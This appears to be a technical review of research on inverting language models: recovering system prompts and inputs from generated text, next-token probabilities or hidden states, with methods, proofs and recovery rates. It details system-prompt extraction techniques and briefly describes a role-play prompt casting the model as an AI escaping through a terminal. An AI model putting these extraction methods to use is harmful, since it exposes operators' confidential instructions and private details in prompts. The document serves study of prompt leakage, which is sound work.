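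One prompt from the Awesome collection tells the model to play an AI that is trying to escape through a computer terminal, bans explanations, and discourages commands such as "curl" and "wget". Both reconstructions that Zhang and colleagues print keep the escape story but omit these restrictions. The tuned version adds an instruction to list the files in the current directory, probably because the model did this in its answers and the inverter reconstructed the behaviour as an instruction.

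Zhang and colleagues warn that output2prompt may fail to recover worked examples exactly. These examples show the model a few inputs with the desired answers. Suppose a system prompt contains three film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". Many other sets of reviews would teach the same task and lead to the same label for a new review. An observer could therefore work out the task from the model's labels, but not the original reviews, unless the model repeated some of their wording.

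### Could the probabilities reveal an unused rule?

The equations for the unused rule assume that it has no effect on the answer. But a real target model processes the whole system prompt, so the rule probably changes its next-token probabilities slightly, even if the most likely answer stays the same. Morris and colleagues' synonym experiment makes this plausible, since replacing one early word changed the next-token probabilities many tokens later.

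Sampled text would also reflect such a change, but very weakly. Let $D$ be the KL divergence between the distributions of answers with and without the rule. To have only about a 1% chance of missing the difference, an observer would need roughly

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 100}{D}$$

answers. If $D$ were 0.001, this would be about 4,600 answers, even for an observer who knew both distributions. Someone who could see the probabilities might detect the change in a single answer, provided that rounding hadn't erased it. Working out what the rule says would be harder than detecting that something had changed.

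The PILS results don't settle the question, because a low score on a whole prompt doesn't show whether the inverter missed the rules in use or the unused ones. A more direct test could work as follows:

1. Researchers write several thousand system prompts, each with a main role, a keyword and one of ten second roles. They choose the second role at random, so nobody can guess it from the rest of the prompt.
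2. They send the target model ordinary questions without the keyword, and record its greedy answers and the full distribution at every step.
3. They train one inverter on the text and another on the text with the distributions. Each has to name the second role.
4. They test both inverters on main roles and keywords that weren't in the training data. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.
5. As a check, they repeat the test with the keyword in the message. The text inverter should then do well.

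The strictest comparison would use only the cases in which all ten second roles lead to the same greedy answer. The text would then contain no clue to the second role, and any accuracy reliably above 10% would have to come from the probabilities. The same design would work for a formatting rule or a prohibition that the question doesn't trigger.

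## Whether lost content is missing from the distribution or only unread

When logit2text turns "Andrejs Kisins" into "André", the target model's next-token distribution may hardly depend on the full name, in which case no inverter could recover it. Or the distribution may contain the name in a form that this inverter can't use. The error would reflect how much context the distribution encodes only in the first case.

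*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that no prompt content is missing. It proves that, under certain assumptions, different prompts almost surely lead to different final hidden states. It concludes that if an inversion method fails, "it is not because the information is missing".

### Why two prompts almost never collide

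The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the type of model in all of these experiments, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It assumes that the initial weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution and that training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. It also assumes that every component is real-analytic, meaning that the function equals its Taylor series near every point.

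Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the final hidden state that a model with weights $\theta$ computes for prompt $s$. The proof has five steps:

1. Take two different prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and define $g(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$. This is zero only for weights at which the two prompts collide.
2. Because $g$ is real-analytic, it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a line has no area.
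3. It isn't zero everywhere, because some choice of weights separates the prompts. For example, one attention head could copy the first token that differs into the last position.
4. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of making the two prompts collide. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the same is true of all pairs at once.
5. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it can't squash a region that has volume into a set that has none. Training therefore doesn't create collisions either.

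Someone could build in an exception, for instance by giving two tokens exactly the same vector. The proof also doesn't cover models with weights rounded to a few bits or activation functions with a sharp corner.

Step 3 needs only one choice of weights that separates the prompts, and a trained model's weights may be very different from that choice. The theorem therefore guarantees that the distance between two hidden states isn't zero but gives no minimum. It also applies to real numbers with unlimited digits, while computers store each number in a fixed number of bits.

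With 16 bits per entry, some different prompts must produce the same final hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, this state has 4,096 entries, so it can take at most $2^{65,536}$ values. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, possible prompts outnumber these values once they reach 3,863 tokens, and the model accepts much longer prompts. However, nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, and the number of possible short prompts is far below the limit.

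### The collision tests

To look for collisions in trained models, Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two collections of mostly web text and a collection of Python code. They compared the final hidden states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs per model, and counted a distance below $10^{-6}$ as a collision. They found none. The smallest distance in the final layer was 0.620 for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.274 for Mistral 7B and 9.020 for Phi-4-mini. (A second table gives 1.274 for Llama, which may be a copying error.)

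The researchers also took the 10 prompts whose hidden states were closest to those of other prompts, added every token in the vocabulary to each one, and compared the results. They again found no collisions. They report comparing more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B. That number fits Gemma's vocabulary, but GPT-2's smaller one would give only about 12.6 billion.

These tests leave out the pairs that matter most for inversion. Two random prompts differ almost everywhere, and the pairs in the second test differ only in their last token, which feeds directly into the hidden state being compared. To recover a surname, an inverter has to separate prompts that differ in one word in the middle. Morris and colleagues came closer to this case in their synonym experiment, and found mostly tiny differences.

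Nikolaou and colleagues also rounded the models' weights to 8 or 4 bits and still found no collisions. They say rounding more than doubles the smallest distance, but their figures support this for all three models at 8 bits and only one at 4 bits. Rounding the weights only produces a slightly different model, while an observer has to deal with rounding in the outputs.

### From the hidden state to the distribution

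An observer sees probabilities, not hidden states, so the argument needs one more step. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Two hidden states $h$ and $h'$ therefore give the same distribution exactly when

$$(w_i - w_r) \cdot (h - h') = 0 \quad \text{for every token } i$$

where $w_i$ is the row of the output matrix for token $i$ and $r$ is a reference token. If the differences between rows span all the dimensions of the hidden state, this is possible only when $h = h'$.

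The condition fails, for example, in a toy model with two-entry hidden states and an output matrix whose rows are $(1, 1)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(2, 1)$. The second entry of the hidden state adds the same amount to all three logits, so changing it never affects the distribution. In Llama 2 7B, the condition holds if the 31,999 row differences span 4,096 dimensions, as they would for almost any matrix of that size. The compression theorem of Nazir and colleagues relies on the same condition, and they report that they easily avoid problems with it in practice.

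So in exact arithmetic, the full next-token distribution almost certainly identifies the prompt. But changing the hidden state in some directions may shift every logit by nearly the same amount, which would change the probabilities very little. The argument doesn't extend to generated text, because two different distributions can have the same most likely token.

### Why distinct is weaker than recoverable

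Suppose a model with two-entry hidden states receives two prompts that differ only in a name. The numbers are invented:

$$h_{\text{Anna}} = (1.000,\ 2.000), \qquad h_{\text{Emma}} = (1.003,\ 2.004)$$

The distance between the two vectors is 0.005, which is 5,000 times the threshold in the collision tests, so the prompts count as distinct. But if the observer gets these numbers rounded to two decimal places, both vectors become $(1.00, 2.00)$ and the observer can't recover the name from them.

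With three decimal places, the name is recoverable for someone who knows the rest of the prompt and can run the target model. They compute the hidden state for each candidate name and pick the closer one. This tolerates some error. For the case where an observer has the hidden state at every position, Nikolaou and colleagues prove that recovery succeeds if the error $e$ at each position satisfies

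$$\lVert e \rVert < \frac{\Delta}{2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest distance between the hidden states of any two candidate tokens. In the example, the limit is 0.0025.

A trained inverter has a much harder task, because it isn't given the rest of the prompt. If changing "a bad driver" to "a poor driver" moves the hidden state by 0.5, the inverter has to estimate the effect of the wording to within about half a percent to detect the name. It also has to learn to do this from examples that contain neither prompt.

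*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It accepts that all language models are invertible in a restricted sense, but calls a model invertible only if someone can find an inversion function in practice. Xu and colleagues' definition of usable information expresses the same idea in bits.

A perfect match helps an observer only if they can find the prompt that produces it. If they have the hidden states at every position, finding a 20-token prompt to Llama 2 takes at most 640,000 checks, because they can find the tokens one at a time. There are about $10^{90}$ possible prompts of that length to search when they have only the last hidden state, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work.

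### What trained inverters leave unread

If a better inverter recovers more from the same outputs, then the weaker one must have missed something. Morris and colleagues tested this with inverters of three sizes on distributions from the smallest GPT-2:

| Inverter parameters | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 38.5 | 60.1 |
| 220 million | 44.5 | 65.4 |
| 738 million | 47.8 | 67.5 |

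The 9.3-point rise in BLEU is about four standard errors, and the scores were still rising at the largest size. Morris and colleagues didn't estimate an upper bound. Part of the rise may come from better guessing, because a larger T5 is better at predicting what people are likely to write. Guessing is unlikely to explain all of it, since a small inverter that received only the highest probability scored just 4.6.

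The size of the target model hardly affected how much of the prompt could be recovered. Morris and colleagues infer that the distributions of small and large GPT-2 models contain similar amounts of information. They contrast this with image classifiers, which earlier research found harder to invert when they have more layers. But they used the 60-million-parameter inverter for every target, and it might be too small to use any extra information about the prompt in the larger models' distributions.

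The same problem affects their test of 32-bit numbers, in which BLEU rose by only about one point. Rounding doesn't seem to limit this inverter, but another one might recover more of the prompt from the extra digits.

Training data can make an even larger difference than size. Skapars and colleagues trained three text inverters on different kinds of prompt and tested them on the same children's stories, giving each inverter the same 25-token outputs from the target model. The inverter trained on random tokens recovered 1.5% of the prompts exactly, the one trained on Reddit comments 8.9%, and the one trained on children's stories 29.4%. Some of the improvement must come from having learned how such stories usually go, but the first two inverters' scores are clearly a poor measure of how much information about the prompts the outputs contained.

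Some lost content may also be in the distribution but hard to find. Morris and colleagues note that when logit2text replaced *Of Mice and Men* with *The Catcher in the Rye*, the raw probabilities didn't favor either title. If the distribution identifies the book, the evidence must be spread over many other tokens.

They also tried to correct such errors with a second inverter, which received the observed distribution, a guess at the prompt and the distribution that the guess produces. In principle, a mismatch between the two distributions shows that the guess is wrong. But BLEU was 58.7 after one correction and 56.4 after five, no better than the original inverter's 59.2. Most of the guesses in the second inverter's training data had a BLEU below 20, so few of them contained only the small errors that remain in a good reconstruction.

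### Searching for a prompt that fits

The search algorithm of Skapars and colleagues makes better use of the same comparison by improving each guess with the target model's weights. From one distribution, it recovered 79.5% of random prompts of up to ten tokens, compared with 3.9% for a trained inverter. On natural text of the same lengths, it recovered 87.6% of prompts from Reddit comments and 95.7% of prompts from children's stories like those the target model was trained on.

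Success depends heavily on prompt length. The table gives the percentage of random prompts that the search recovered exactly from one full distribution, with up to 100,000 iterations per prompt.

| Target model | Vocabulary | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories 33M | 50,257 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 86.7 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 85M | 50,257 | 99.3 | 93.7 | 29.4 | 0.2 |
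| GPT-2 1.5B | 50,257 | 99.7 | 92.2 | 32.9 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 151,936 | 93.2 | 67.4 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 151,936 | 93.8 | 42.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

Skapars and colleagues also recovered individual sentences of up to 17 tokens by running the search from 100 starting points. The search did not exactly recover any of 5,000 messages that contained private details and were 15 to 24 tokens long.

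The drop could mean that longer prompts produce less distinct distributions, or that the search doesn't find them in time. If two prompts had practically the same distribution, the search should sometimes stop at the wrong one. It never did when it had the full distribution of one output token and looked for random prompts of one to three tokens. In tests with prompts of up to five tokens, it also found no match when Skapars and colleagues told it to look for the wrong number of tokens. So the search probably fails because it finds no matching prompt, not because too many prompts match. Skapars and colleagues don't report the same check for prompts of six to ten tokens, where most of the failures occur.

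The search recovers the first and last tokens of a prompt more often than the middle ones. Skapars and colleagues suspect that the distribution retains the most information about the last token, but they have no explanation for why the first token is also recovered more often.

The same check gives a different result for greedy text. When the search had one output token, 98.2% of the prompts it accepted as matches were wrong. Many prompts lead to the same token, so one token doesn't contain enough information to identify the prompt. With 25 tokens, 15.0% of the accepted prompts were wrong, and with 50 or 100, none were. Yet the search recovered only about 17% of the prompts from these longer texts. For very short random prompts, 50 tokens of text may contain nearly enough information to identify the prompt, even though the search usually can't find it.

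### Reading the hidden states at every position

The highest success rates come from methods that use the hidden state at every position of the prompt, along with the target model's weights. Nikolaou and colleagues' SipIt algorithm tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first hidden state, then moves on to the second. It recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average when it used gradients to order the candidates, and more than an hour when it tried them in random order.

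*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) studied a slower method on the same model. For each position, the method adjusts a continuous vector until the predicted hidden state is close to the observed one, then tests the tokens nearest to that vector and chooses one. On 10-token prompts from web pages, it recovered 66.9% exactly with up to 1,000 adjustment steps and 2,000 candidates per token, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. The hidden states contained the same information in both cases, so the 30-point difference came from the extra computation.

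Słowikowski and Majewski found that their method mostly missed common function words, whose vectors lie close to many others, and recovered words with more content almost perfectly. Logit2text, by contrast, reproduces stock phrases but loses names. Which words are lost therefore depends partly on the recovery method, even when nothing is missing from its input.

| Method | Input | Target weights | Test prompts | Exact match (%) |
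|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained inverter | One distribution | No | Random, 1–10 tokens | 3.9 |
| Search by Skapars and colleagues | One distribution | Yes | Random, 1–10 tokens | 79.5 |
| Search by Skapars and colleagues | One distribution | Yes | Reddit, 1–10 tokens | 87.6 |
| Słowikowski and Majewski | Hidden states at every position | Yes | Web text, 10 tokens | 66.9–97.5 |
| SipIt | Hidden states at every position | Yes | Mostly sentences, 20 tokens | 100 |

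The last two rows don't show that anyone could recover a 20-token prompt from one distribution, because someone who sees only the output doesn't have the hidden states before the last. Each of those states gives direct evidence about the token at its position.

### What transfer between models suggests

Testing an inverter on a model it wasn't trained on gives some idea of what information the inverter has learned to use. Nazir and colleagues trained PILS on Llama 2 chat and tested it on Mistral 7B Instruct, a model from another developer. The two models have different vocabularies, so the researchers used the 24,184 tokens common to both. They calculated which Llama hidden state would come closest to producing Mistral's logprobs for those tokens, and gave the inverter the result. Output2prompt doesn't need this conversion because its input is text. The table gives token F1, with PILS trained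 and tested on 16 steps.

| Test prompts | PILS on Llama 2 chat | PILS on Mistral | output2prompt on Llama 2 chat | output2prompt on Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions-2M | 84.2 | 37.7 | 79.5 | 61.0 |
| Alpaca Code | 82.9 | 43.1 | 80.3 | 69.9 |
| Anthropic HH | 57.8 | 19.1 | 42.7 | 35.9 |

PILS keeps less than half its score on Instructions-2M, while output2prompt keeps about three quarters. Nazir and colleagues speculate that PILS learns features specific to its target model, and that output2prompt has to learn more general ones because it works from text.

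The conversion could also be responsible, since no Llama hidden state reproduces Mistral's logprobs exactly. But logit2text also did much worse on the larger Llama 2 models, where it needs no conversion. PILS had a token F1 of only 47.4 on the 13B version. So both inverters probably depend heavily on the weights of the model whose outputs they were trained on.

This fits the injectivity theorem, under which every prompt leaves a distinct trace, though the trace need not mean anything in another model. A word in the answer, by contrast, means much the same whichever model generated it. Inverters that use probabilities may recover exact wording partly from traces that are little more than side effects of the target model's weights, which would explain why they score high on that model but transfer poorly to others.

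### Which losses are evidence about the distribution

When different prompts produce the same output at the precision the observer gets, the content that distinguishes them is missing from the output, not just unread. For example, a model can answer "2" to both "1+1" and "3-1", and nearly any single greedy token could likewise have come from different prompts. Rounding can also make the probabilities for different prompts identical, although nobody has measured how often this happens with ordinary prompts.

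A trained inverter's failure to recover text from a full distribution is mainly evidence about the inverter. Logit2text recovered only 1.4% of surnames from the Llama 2 base model, but the distribution may still have held information about the other 98.6%. The much higher score for countries suggests that they affect the distribution more than surnames do, or that they were more common in training.

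Truncating the distribution to its top 20 probabilities may permanently discard information about the prompt. Morris and colleagues found that scores also dropped when they kept the top 10,000, but probably because the inversion model failed to use the information that remained.

A direct test for names could start with prompts that are known except for the name:

1. Researchers run the target model on each prompt and record the next-token distribution, rounded to 16 bits.
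2. On different hardware, which introduces small numerical differences, they run the same prompt with each of 1,000 possible names in the gap.
3. They rank the names by how close their distributions are to the recorded one.

If the true name usually ranked first, logit2text's failures with names would be due to the inverter. If it ranked first only about as often as expected by chance, the name's effect would be too small to distinguish from ordinary numerical error, and a better inverter wouldn't help. The test gives an upper limit on recovery because a real observer would also have to work out the rest of the prompt.

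### Whether the target model uses the content

Content can be present in a distribution, and even recoverable from it, with little effect on what the model writes. In the prompt about Jack Bruton's driving tests, the surname may change thousands of probabilities in their later decimal places without changing the answer. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that injectivity provides a sound basis for studying causes inside a model, but a distinct hidden state shows only that the prompt affected that state, not that the difference affects what the model writes.

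To find out whether the model uses a detail, researchers have to change that detail and see whether the likely answers change. KL divergence suits this test because it gives most weight to likely tokens. In the synonym experiment, it was close to zero far from the changed word, so the choice of synonym, though still detectable there, made almost no difference to the next word.

A transformer keeps internal vectors for every token of the prompt and can use them at every step, so a detail that has no detectable effect on the first next-token distribution can still determine a word much later in the answer. Failing to recover the detail from that first distribution therefore doesn't show that the model has lost it.
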